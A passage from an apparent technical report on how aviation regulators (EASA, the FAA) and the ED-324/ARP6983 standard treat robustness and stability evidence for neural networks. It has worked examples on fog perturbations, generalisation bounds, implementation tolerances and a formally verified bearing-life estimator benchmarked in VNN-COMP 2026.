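LM-13 covers conditions that change the input much more than noise does, and EASA gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision. The objective also calls for test cases from outside the ODD and for adversarial cases, which aren't derived from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour.

Fog shows how badly a ball fits this objective. In a crude model, uniform fog of strength t mixes each pixel value v with a grey value of 0.7:

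v′ = (1 − t)v + 0.7t.

At t = 0.3 a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.21, or about 54 grey levels. A max-norm ball around the clear image would need a radius of at least 0.21 to contain the foggy one, and it would also contain many images that look nothing like fog. The images produced by this formula form a straight line between the clear image and a plain grey one. Along that line, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in t, so a tool can check each piece in turn. The proof would be exact for the formula, but real fog thickens with distance, and how far the result applies to a real approach depends on how closely the formula matches real fog.

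EASA describes formal methods under LM-13 as "a promising MOC with this objective", but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations in the current state of research. This is the paper's most direct comment on the kind of evidence a certificate provides. The limitation matters because small neighbourhoods of test images do not include fog, snow or inputs from outside the ODD, unless a developer builds a special perturbation set like the one above.

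The one use that EASA goes on to describe is finding additional training data. Tools based on mixed-integer linear programming, the solver technique outlined in the previous section, could search, as an adversary would, for inputs that make the network fail. The developer would add these inputs to the dataset and retrain. For the two-input network at radius 0.6, such a search could return the point (1, −0.1), where the label flips to B. Before using the point for training, the developer has to decide whether A is the correct answer there, because the solver cannot determine this.

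The useful result of this procedure is the counterexample, so a tool that missed some attacks would still be worth running. A certificate, however, is reliable only if the tool is sound. Retraining also changes the weights, so certificates for the earlier network no longer apply and the developer has to certify the new one. EASA warns more generally that returning to the data or training steps may invalidate the test dataset and require a new, independent one. That could happen here if the adversarial images are altered copies of test images.

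### Generalisation and coverage

Under LM-14 the applicant uses the test data to check the generalisation bounds promised under LM-04. Such a bound limits the gap between the error a developer measures and the error to expect in operation. EASA quotes a classic result for a network trained on n examples. With probability above 1 − δ, the gap G satisfies

G < √{[d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n},

where d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, expresses how complicated a pattern the family of models can fit. To bring the bound down to one percentage point with d = 1,000, a developer needs about 124 million training examples. Since d for a large network is far higher, it's easy to see why EASA considers these bounds often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

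The alternative it mentions is a bound obtained in testing, which doesn't depend on the model's complexity but requires a large test dataset. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test images are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

This route could also make local certificates more informative, although EASA doesn't propose combining the two. The share of operational images that a tool can certify at a given radius can be estimated like any other rate. If a developer freezes the network, draws 18,400 images at random from the conditions of use and certifies 95% of them, the true share lies between 94% and 96% with the same confidence. The result is statistical and doesn't identify which of the remaining images are dangerous, but it connects proofs about single images to the ODD as a whole.

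LM-16 requires the applicant to confirm that verification of the trained model is complete, with different criteria for performance and stability. For performance, the tests should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. With five parameters, for example time of day, visibility, distance, approach angle and runway surface, each divided into four bands, there are 1,024 combinations of bands but only 160 pairs, and 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair. For stability, the criterion is "coverage of the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", where the constituent is the part of the system that contains the network. EASA gives no rule for counting this coverage. Even one certified image for each of the 1,024 combinations would leave nearly all the images in each combination unexamined, so the applicant has to propose a measure of coverage and defend it.

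### From the trained model to the aircraft

All the LM objectives concern the network as trained. Engineers then freeze its weights, convert it to another file format and adapt it to the target hardware. EASA distinguishes optimisations that don't affect the network's behaviour from those that do, which belong in the learning process. It gives pruning (removing weights) and quantisation (storing numbers with less precision) as examples of changes that may affect behaviour. But the changes permitted during implementation include the choice of arithmetic, such as a fixed-point format, which is hard to distinguish from quantisation. In practice, the distinction depends on the tolerances the applicant sets under IMP-01 for differences between the outputs of the trained and implemented models.

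IMP-06 contains the paper's strongest wording on formal methods. The applicant lists the properties that the transformation should preserve and verifies that it has not adversely altered them. EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary for this. Formal methods are an example here, not a requirement. The introduction to the same section also allows the applicant to analyse the implementation, or to run the same test dataset and obtain the same results.

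Local robustness could be one of the properties on the list. Suppose the inference model's output differs from the trained model's by at most 0.05 at every point in the ball. In the two-input example, interval arithmetic showed that the trained model's output stays above 1 − 4r. The label remains A after conversion if that bound exceeds 0.05, so the radius within which interval arithmetic can prove robustness shrinks from 0.25 to 0.2375. With exact analysis, it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.475.

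The condition "at every point" is hard to establish, because comparing the two models on test data measures their difference only on those inputs, and the difference may be larger elsewhere in the ball. The applicant needs either a proof that bounds the difference throughout the ball or a new robustness proof for the inference model that accounts for the arithmetic it actually uses. The second option can also help the applicant avoid IMP-07, which requires an analysis of differences between the training and target platforms. That objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform.

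IMP-09 repeats the stability objective for the inference model, with the same verification cases throughout the ODD. IMP-10 repeats the robustness objective but omits adversarial cases and formal methods. The search for damaging inputs that EASA suggests under LM-13 would thus take place before conversion. If rounding created a new weakness, the applicant would have to catch it through IMP-06 or with cases beyond those listed in IMP-10. IMP-12, the completeness check for the inference model, also omits LM-16's item on stability coverage, although IMP-09 still covers the whole ODD.

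### Networks that the applicant did not train

The objectives apply unevenly when an applicant buys a network or adapts an existing one. For an off-the-shelf network that the applicant still has to convert, LM-12 and LM-13 apply in full, but LM-02, under which an applicant would normally set the size of the perturbation, does not apply. The applicant would have to take that size from the requirements for the constituent as a whole, which still apply.

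If the supplier delivers a finished inference model, LM-12 and LM-13 also no longer apply, and the applicant demonstrates stability and robustness under IMP-09 and IMP-10. Formal methods appear under LM-13 but not under IMP-10, so this applicant has less encouragement to use them. Using them may also be harder in practice, because most verification tools need the network's weights, which a supplier may not want to disclose.

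Objectives LM-01 to LM-15 all apply to transfer learning, in which a developer retrains an existing network for a new task. Certificates supplied with the original network are not evidence that the retrained one is robust.

### Assurance levels and use cases

Chapter D adjusts the objectives to the risk of each application, a principle that EASA calls proportionality. However, LM-12, LM-13 and their means of compliance do not link the size of a perturbation or the number of cases to the assurance level, so a higher DAL does not by itself imply a larger radius.

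Other learning objectives do depend on criticality. More critical applications may face stricter requirements for the independence of the test data. EASA also limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, to DAL D and its equivalents for now, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to establish for it. Since EASA also initially excludes DAL A and B, the main candidates for certificates under Issue 2 are supervised networks at DAL C and D. Issue 2 does not currently cover functions whose failure would be catastrophic, where a mathematical proof might seem most valuable.

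The annex of use cases includes a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing, and a tool that predicts aircraft trajectories for air traffic management. EASA describes them as demonstrators to which it has partially applied the guidelines, so they are not precedents for approval. A single stability threshold would not work across these systems. Landing guidance starts from camera images, where the perturbation might be pixel noise or haze. The trajectory tool estimates continuous quantities, the rates of climb and descent. An applicant would have to state how many feet per minute its estimate may shift for a given change in the input, and ISO/IEC's sensitivity criterion would fit better than a test for an unchanged label.

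### From Issue 1 to the proposed Issue 3

Issue 1, from December 2021, covered only systems that assist a human. EASA listed "elaborating pertinent guarantees on robustness" among the challenges that issue addressed. The corresponding phrase in Issue 2 is "ensuring robustness". The older wording is closer to what a certificate provides, but the change may be only editorial.

In Issue 1, EASA planned to complete the means of compliance through certification projects and industry standards. In the draft of Issue 2, released on 24 February 2023, EASA (2023) added research projects, in particular MLEAP, a study of how authorities could approve machine learning. The final version names MLEAP as a source of refinements for LM-13, LM-14 and IMP-10. It names no such source for the stability objectives, LM-12 and IMP-09, where an applicant with local certificates would most need the detail.

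EASA states that following this non-binding guidance does not guarantee final approval. Even so, it reports that it is already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with novel features that the existing specifications don't cover. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task of writing formal rules, names Issue 2 as the basis for that work. EASA intends the result to be a framework of generic rules and acceptable means of compliance.

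EASA (2026) dates the proposed Issue 3 to 3 June 2026. EASA announced that it adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 applications, in which a human may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention any change to the stability or robustness objectives.

*Proportionality* may change, however. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, an application that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA adopts the idea, some applicants would face a lighter set of objectives for the same network, even though they could prove no more about it.

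In September 2026 EASA was still calling the document a proposal, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the June text as the latest version. The final text could differ noticeably. Issue 2 took just over a year to go from draft to publication, growing from 240 pages to 283 and adding provisions for unsupervised learning to a draft that had been restricted to supervised learning. An applicant preparing a case now would do better to cite the objectives in Issue 2 and treat the June text as a sign of where EASA is heading.

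## ED-324/ARP6983, EASA's proposed specifications and the FAA

EASA sets out what it expects of applicants in its concept paper, but aircraft approvals normally rest on rules and recognised standards. Robustness evidence could gain a firmer basis in approvals through the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, the rules EASA is drafting, or agreements between the FAA and individual applicants. In autumn 2026 the standard and the EASA rules were still drafts, but the FAA had already agreed with one applicant on how to show compliance for a small neural network.

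### An industry standard capped at DAL C

EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International, an American engineering standards organisation, are writing a single text that each will publish under its own number. EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE's committee G-34 have worked as a joint committee since 2019, with contributors from industry, universities and the authorities, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organisations to an FAA meeting.

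The standard adds a layer for machine learning between the existing system-level standard and the software and hardware standards, which stay as they are. Its first issue covers models trained by supervised learning whose weights don't change in service. They may run on crewed or uncrewed aircraft or in air traffic systems on the ground. The applicant still starts with a hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the resulting level is above DAL C or its equivalent for ground systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on even initial guidance for DAL A or B.

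Certificates hold for one fixed network, so they suit the models in the first issue, whose weights are frozen. These models give the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding effects on some hardware. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's web page, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for these models.

The first issue leaves out information security, which a separate subgroup is studying. A robustness certificate covers both accidental and malicious changes that stay within the perturbation set, but an applicant probably couldn't use the first issue to claim credit for protection against an attacker.

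### Where the perturbation enters

The unit of assurance in ED-324 is the machine-learning constituent, which contains one or more models together with the data processing they need. Verification tools usually analyse the network alone, so a certificate is usually evidence about only part of the constituent.

Suppose the processing software multiplies every pixel value by three to restore contrast in a hazy image. Noise of 0.01 at the camera becomes 0.03 at the network's input, so a certificate with radius 0.03 at that input covers noise of only 0.01 at the camera. If the software chooses the multiplier from the image, noise also changes the multiplier, and the proof has to include that step. An applicant who quotes a radius should therefore state whether it applies before or after processing.

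The standard also covers implementation on aircraft hardware. Engineers may divide a constituent among several software and hardware items, and the applicant must ensure that the implementation preserves the trained model's performance characteristics. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify this item by item and must compare the integrated items with the trained model. Robustness properties present the same difficulty, because they concern the output of the whole network and one item may compute only some of its layers.

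### The draft on robustness and formal methods

The text of SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation on Draft 7 doesn't define stability or robustness, or mention formal methods. This is weak evidence about the draft itself, because a short set of slides can easily omit what a full standard contains. The draft is not freely available. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025 and required non-members to register for access. The committee's December 2024 taxonomy of AI terms is a possible source of definitions, but it sets no objectives for applicants.

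The presentation describes the general approach as performance-based, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network can meet such a threshold without being locally robust. If it misclassifies 50 of 10,000 test images, it meets a 99% accuracy threshold, yet a change of one grey level might flip the label on many of the other 9,950. If the final objectives cover only performance on data, certificates would be additional evidence that the objectives don't require. If they also require stability under noise, as EASA's concept paper does, certificates could be direct evidence that an objective has been met.

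The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known defects. A counterexample that a verification tool finds close to a test image is a known input on which the network goes wrong, but the presentation gives no rule for deciding whether it is a tolerable defect or grounds for rejecting the model. An applicant would need to settle this with the authority before starting the analysis, since a tool that searches thousands of neighbourhoods will probably find some counterexamples.

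### Publication slips to the end of 2026

SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still counted ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development. In late October EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

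The companion reports have been delayed further. The committee had planned to publish its use cases in the second quarter of 2026, showing how developers can apply the standard to different applications. EUROCAE's target for these and for a separate volume of supporting information is now 30 June 2027. Even if ED-324 appears on time, its first users will spend six months without the official examples, which might show how to choose and justify a perturbation.

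A second issue is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

Once published, the standard will still need recognition from EASA and the FAA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's conditions are that the standard continue to serve both aircraft certification and air traffic management, keep its full end-to-end technical scope, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. EASA's main concern was whether the text would be ready in time to support its own rulemaking.

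### EASA's proposed specifications

That rulemaking produced its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA based the proposed specifications on Issue 2 of its concept paper and wrote them in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act. That section includes Article 15, so the NPA translates the Act's broad robustness requirement into aviation terms.

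The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan reports that it applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which corresponds to Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's scheme. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) adds that it covers data-driven systems and allows what EASA calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

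EASA described further limits in trade-magazine comments published in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The agency will at first restrict how critical an AI system may be, and it will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers must train offline and introduce each updated model through a controlled and documented change process. A developer who relies on certificates must therefore rerun the proofs for every update. EASA did not name an assurance level in these comments, and the NPA's limit on criticality may differ from the one in Issue 2.

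EASA describes the proposal's treatment of robustness only briefly. In the magazine, the agency refers to structured processes for "verifying performance and robustness" and lists behaviour on data outside the intended operational domain among the problems the specifications address. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA includes robustness testing in AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has verified a model's "generalisation and robustness properties" and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

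None of these descriptions uses the word "stability" or mentions formal methods. But they are summaries and do not reproduce the specifications or the acceptable means of compliance. It is therefore unclear from them whether the NPA keeps the separate objectives for stability in Issue 2 of the concept paper, or its description of formal methods as promising. Applicants would need to check the text of the NPA to find out.

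In the conference paper, EASA also says that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This doesn't directly cover the verifiers that produce robustness certificates, since they normally contain no machine learning. But the same reasoning applies, because a faulty verifier might report a proof where none exists, and later steps might not reveal the error.

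### From general specifications to aircraft rules

The public comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting the agency's responses. Those responses would show whether applicants had asked for numerical criteria or for clearer credit for formal proofs.

EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 but had not published it as of September. The NPA will connect the general framework to the rules for individual parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list 14 numbered regulations for amendment, along with the frameworks for air taxis, aerodrome equipment and ground handling. The first regulation, No 748/2012, governs initial airworthiness, including the certification of new aircraft designs.

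Until EASA and the Commission complete these amendments, aircraft applicants have to use special conditions and Certification Review Items. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers and equipment suppliers had applications under way on this basis, and that the first formal approvals should follow by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 conference paper reports no such approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't describe the evidence in the applications, so the applications offer no precedent for or against robustness certificates.

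### The FAA works from individual projects

The FAA released its first AI roadmap on 24 July 2024, according to The Air Current, more than four years after EASA's. The agency also chose a different order of work from EASA's, proposing in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* to use existing safety requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. Existing regulations require an aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, and this wording does not exclude neural networks. The FAA nevertheless acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

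Two of the roadmap's seven principles bear on robustness proofs. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for *learned* AI, which is fixed before use, and *learning* AI, which adapts in operation. Certificates suit learned AI. The FAA also wants to begin with lower-risk applications and adjust its methods as it gains experience. In the executive summary, it neither endorses nor rejects formal verification of networks, and it recommends no particular verification technique. Slides from FAA (2024) list identifying and evaluating assurance methods as a research objective, which suggests that the agency had not yet chosen among them.

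The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to record how they will resolve a novel certification question. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024, in which it would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early in development.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe an issue paper that the FAA approved for that company. The function recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, and a compact neural network takes the place of a computationally expensive algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a function with minor failure effects, at DAL D, in which the pilot makes the decision. The company first submitted a white paper that described the following:

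- the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected it, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance for several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Being only part of a larger software system did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

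The published summary mentions test results but no proofs, though the issue paper may contain more. This function looks much easier to verify formally than a runway detector, because the network is compact and the algorithm it replaces can supply a reference answer for any input, so the developer doesn't depend on human labels. If test results were enough here, the FAA accepted a neural network at DAL D without requiring certificates, but that is little evidence of what it would require at DAL C.

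### Sensitivity and the finished network

The FAA made its most specific statement about input changes in technical meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The right-hand column below adds what a local certificate could contribute to each.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible contribution of a local certificate |
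|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | None without a trustworthy expected output |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Proof for the certified regions only |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in prediction | None directly |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | None directly |
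| Sensitivity | The change in the output for a perturbation of the input | An upper limit on that change near one input |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers the domain of valid inputs | None |

Sensitivity is very close to local robustness for a regressor, but the published definition does not specify whether the applicant should report a typical change or the largest possible one. The two can differ greatly.

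In the two-input network from the first section, with radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5), the output can move by as much as 0.6 from its central value of 1. If inputs are drawn at random from the same ball, the average movement is only about 0.3. The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Consider an output that adds up 10,000 pixel values with equal weights. If every pixel shifts by r in the same direction, the output changes by 10,000r. If each pixel instead shifts independently by a random amount between −r and r, the standard deviation of the change is

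r√(10,000/3) ≈ 58r,

or about 173 times less. Tests with random noise can estimate the typical change cheaply. The largest change usually requires a proof, and a certificate is the natural form of evidence for it.

The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on the six characteristics and then show how the deployed system meets them. It has a reservation about ED-324 for the same reason, because it considers the document too focused on the development process and not enough on evaluating the finished product. A certificate fits that preference well if the developer computes it for the inference model, because it describes one finished network, regardless of how the developer trained it.

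### Research on higher assurance levels

The FAA and NASA are also considering the Overarching Properties, an alternative to the usual software standards. The applicant argues that a product has three properties, rather than following a prescribed list of activities. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what the users need, *correctness* means that the product behaves as specified, and *innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

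*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's sideways distance and heading from camera images. After an earlier exercise at DAL D, the researchers assumed DAL A to make this one demanding. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report states that it is not FAA policy.

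They argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for a safety-critical application. The safety argument has to connect low-level evidence, including evidence of robustness, to the hazards that engineers identify for the whole aircraft. A certificate could support correctness in such an argument if the specification contained a matching requirement, for instance that a stated amount of camera noise must not shift the estimated distance by more than half a metre. The argument would also need reasons for choosing that amount of noise and that tolerance.

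The study is more useful as a template for arguments than as a test of evidence. When scoring candidate applications, the team weighted the maturity of existing verification evidence at zero and the complexity of the AI at nine.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. These recommendations point towards more AI-specific rules than the FAA's roadmap does. The report also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors a system in operation and can intervene, including when the system receives inputs that no certificate covered.

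### How the two authorities compare

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as top-down, with general guidance before approvals, and the American one as bottom-up, with projects before general guidance. In Europe, an applicant can point to published objectives on stability and robustness and argue that a robustness certificate meets one of them. In the United States, the applicant and the FAA write the requirement together, so a robustness certificate can play a larger role in one project, but the next applicant has less to rely on.

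Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring several emerging methods as acceptable means of compliance, including the formal analysis of neural networks, though this does not mean EASA has accepted it. They report no comparable position from the FAA.

EASA and the FAA agree on starting with fixed models and less critical functions. EASA includes ethics in its framework, while AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) notes that the FAA places it outside its roadmap. This difference has no obvious effect on robustness evidence. Their disagreement about whether to assess the development process or the deployed product could have a large effect, because they might recognise different parts of ED-324, or only one agency might recognise it at all.

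An aircraft maker that sells in both markets would then have to prepare two sets of evidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies agreed to harmonise approval pathways for advanced aviation technologies and to speed up the integration of automated flight-deck systems. The reported commitments do not mention machine learning specifically. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects, in which both authorities would review the same system early and work out shared acceptance criteria. A project that included robustness proofs would be especially informative, because each authority would have to decide how much weight to give the same certificate as evidence.

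## The EASA and Collins Aerospace study of a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined robustness proofs in a research project that did not seek any approval. They published the project's report, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), in April 2023. According to EASA, the report addresses the concept paper's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. These objectives are LM-11 and LM-12 in Issue 2 of the paper.

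The test case was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explains that the estimate is used for maintenance on the ground. The project also combined formal methods with statistics to check data quality.

### The network

Engineers call this quantity remaining useful life. A maintenance team with a good estimate can replace a bearing when it is nearly worn out instead of at fixed intervals. Collins Aerospace also suggests using such estimates in flight to tell pilots the condition of components. That use would require a separate safety assessment.

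Collins made the estimator public through VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of the network, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The inputs are sensor measurements from successive time steps. For example, 20 quantities recorded at 20 steps would make 400 inputs. The output is a single number, the estimated remaining life.

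All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the data to pick out patterns. They differ in number of filters and window size. Their only activation function is ReLU, so their output is piecewise linear and the exact solver methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2 can in principle handle them.

### Stability, monotonicity and if-then properties

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the estimator's requirements into mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. Their stability is local robustness for a regressor. In the public benchmark only some inputs may change, so if S is the set of those inputs and δ is a percentage of each reading, the property is

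|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ|xᵢ| for i in S and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i.

A made-up estimator with two vibration readings, v₁ and a later one v₂, shows how this works:

f(v₁, v₂) = 300 − 40v₂ − 60·ReLU(v₂ − v₁).

The estimator subtracts hours for strong vibration and more hours if the vibration is increasing. For the readings (2, 3), the estimate is 120 hours. If both readings can be off by 10%, the estimate ranges from 78 to 162 hours. This is a change of at most 42 hours, so the property holds with a tolerance of 50 hours. If the readings can be off by 12%, the change can reach 50.4 hours and the property fails.

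A symmetric tolerance sets the same limit on errors in both directions, although their consequences differ. An estimate that is 50 hours too low wastes part of a bearing's life, while one that is 50 hours too high may leave a worn bearing in service. A safety requirement might therefore limit only upward changes in the estimate, or set a smaller tolerance for them.

Monotonicity expresses the idea that more wear should not lead to a longer predicted life, but it is easy to formalize incorrectly. In the example, raising only the earlier reading from 2 to 2.4 increases the estimate from 120 to 144 hours. This is sensible because the vibration is now rising more slowly, but it would violate a rule that a higher reading must never increase the estimate. Kirov and colleagues avoid this rule by using monotonicity to describe the sequence of values that one indicator takes within a window, not remaining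 life as a function of that indicator.

One formula that fits this description adds a shift sₜ to the indicator's value at each time step t and requires

f(x′) ≤ f(x) whenever 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_T,

where T is the last step and higher values mean more wear. The shifts never shrink along the window, so the changed sequence shows wear that is at least as severe and growing at least as fast. The two-reading estimator satisfies this condition, since neither of the terms it subtracts can get smaller.

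*Monotonicity* has another meaning in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023), a separate study that includes a network for turbine life. That study applies the term to how the estimated life itself changes over time. A bearing estimator could meet one requirement and fail the other, so an applicant who claims monotonicity should give the formula.

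The benchmark also includes if-then properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges:

a ≤ f(x) ≤ b whenever lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i.

A network that always output "500 hours" would satisfy the other two kinds of property but fail an if-then property requiring a short remaining life when vibration is severe. However, someone has to specify the expected range, which for bearings takes engineering knowledge that a proof cannot provide.

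The names of the properties vary between the documents. The competition uses "robustness" for what Kirov and colleagues call stability. In the presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Collins researcher Cofer uses "robustness" for behaviour near the boundary of the operational design domain. Cofer compares this with the abnormal inputs in DO-178C's robustness tests. An if-then property could express this kind of robustness if its input ranges lay along the boundary, but a small ball around a typical test point could not.

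### How large the perturbations are

The benchmark's robustness properties use perturbations of 5% to 40% on 2 to 16 inputs. The monotonic shifts range from 5% to 20%. A script picks random points from the test dataset and generates a property around each. The difficulty of the if-then properties depends on the width of their input ranges.

The benchmark perturbs at most 16 inputs, which is 4% of the smallest window and 2% of the largest. Its proofs are therefore better suited to isolated bad readings than to ordinary sensor noise, which affects every reading at once. Even a proof for perturbations of 40% does not cover a window in which all 400 readings are off by 1%. It may not cover a single faulty sensor either, because a sensor that drifts throughout a window of 20 time steps changes 20 inputs.

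The small number of changing inputs also makes the proofs easier, because a verification tool can split a box with 16 varying inputs into smaller boxes far more effectively than one with thousands. A computer could also test every combination of low, normal and high values for the 16 readings, about 43 million (3¹⁶) in total, whereas the same test would be impossible for even a small image. These tests would not be a proof, since a ReLU network can reach its extreme output between the tested values.

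The competition's description does not state what the percentages refer to. For a temperature sensor with a range of −40 °C to 160 °C and a current reading of 80 °C, 5% of the reading is 4 degrees and 5% of the range is 10 degrees. If the percentages refer to the reading, a reading of 0 °C would allow no perturbation. The description also leaves the output tolerance to the individual property files, so readers cannot judge how demanding a property is from the percentages alone.

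More importantly for an applicant, the description does not derive the percentages from any sensor's accuracy. The ranges give tool developers a mixture of problems, which a competition needs, but an applicant working to LM-02 might need a perturbation of 2% for one sensor and 30% for another.

### From every window to the test set

The estimator should be stable on every window it may receive, which is a global requirement. Kirov and colleagues replaced it with a representative set of local requirements, one around each point of the test dataset. Existing tools can verify these local properties efficiently, and a developer can run the checks in parallel.

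The local proofs imply the global property only if the test points are close enough together. Suppose a tool has proved at each test point t that the estimate changes by at most ε within radius r, with all inputs allowed to vary. Suppose also that every possible window x lies within a smaller distance η of some test point. Any x′ within r − η of x is then within r of the same t, and

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(t)| + |f(t) − f(x)| ≤ 2ε.

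The network would therefore be stable everywhere, but with a smaller radius and twice the tolerance.

The bearing benchmark cannot meet these conditions because its proofs allow only 2 to 16 of the 400 inputs to vary. Two real windows almost always differ in more readings than that, so a window recorded on the next flight will almost certainly lie outside every certified set, even if it closely resembles a test window. Even if all 400 inputs could vary, covering the whole domain would take an impossible number of test points.

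This leaves a statistical estimate of the share of in-service windows on which the property holds, and the estimate depends on how the applicant collected the data. Windows that start one step apart share almost all their readings, so 10,000 windows from ten bearings provide much less evidence than 10,000 windows from different bearings. The usual confidence formulas assume independent samples, so applying them to overlapping windows would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

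Even a representative sample of the windows in service can contain few from the end of a bearing's life, when an overestimate is most dangerous. If a bearing lasts 1,000 hours and the system records one window per hour, only 5% of the windows come from the last 50 hours. An applicant could certify 95% of all windows without certifying any from those hours. Reporting the results separately for each stage of wear would make sense.

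Kirov and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the global requirement and its local replacements. In a note, they leave to future work both empirical evidence for the reduction and analytical bounds on its error. The turbine-network study tested "global" robustness on 100 consecutive time steps, a longer stretch of data but still a sample.

In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins also presented a method that does not rely on test points. The method divides the input space into regions, refines them at several resolutions, and uses a solver based on abstract interpretation to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each region. It is meant for networks that approximate a function over a low-dimensional, bounded input space. That makes it a poor fit for a bearing-life estimator that has hundreds of inputs and whose true output is unknown until the bearing fails.

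### Combining proofs with a search for failures

Kirov and colleagues wrote the properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verification tool. To settle more properties and handle larger problems, they then developed a two-step method that uses abstract interpretation to search for a proof and simulation to search for a counterexample.

EASA and Collins Aerospace report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. This finding is about the method and does not mean that the estimator met all its requirements, since a counterexample demonstrates the method just as well as a proof does.

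### The same benchmark in 2026

The competition first included the estimator in 2022 (*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*) and has used the same perturbation ranges for it since. The 2026 edition had 62 problems, each pairing one of the three networks with a property and a time limit. The limits added up to six hours, or just under six minutes per problem on average. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report.

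| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v, nnenum, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 62 |

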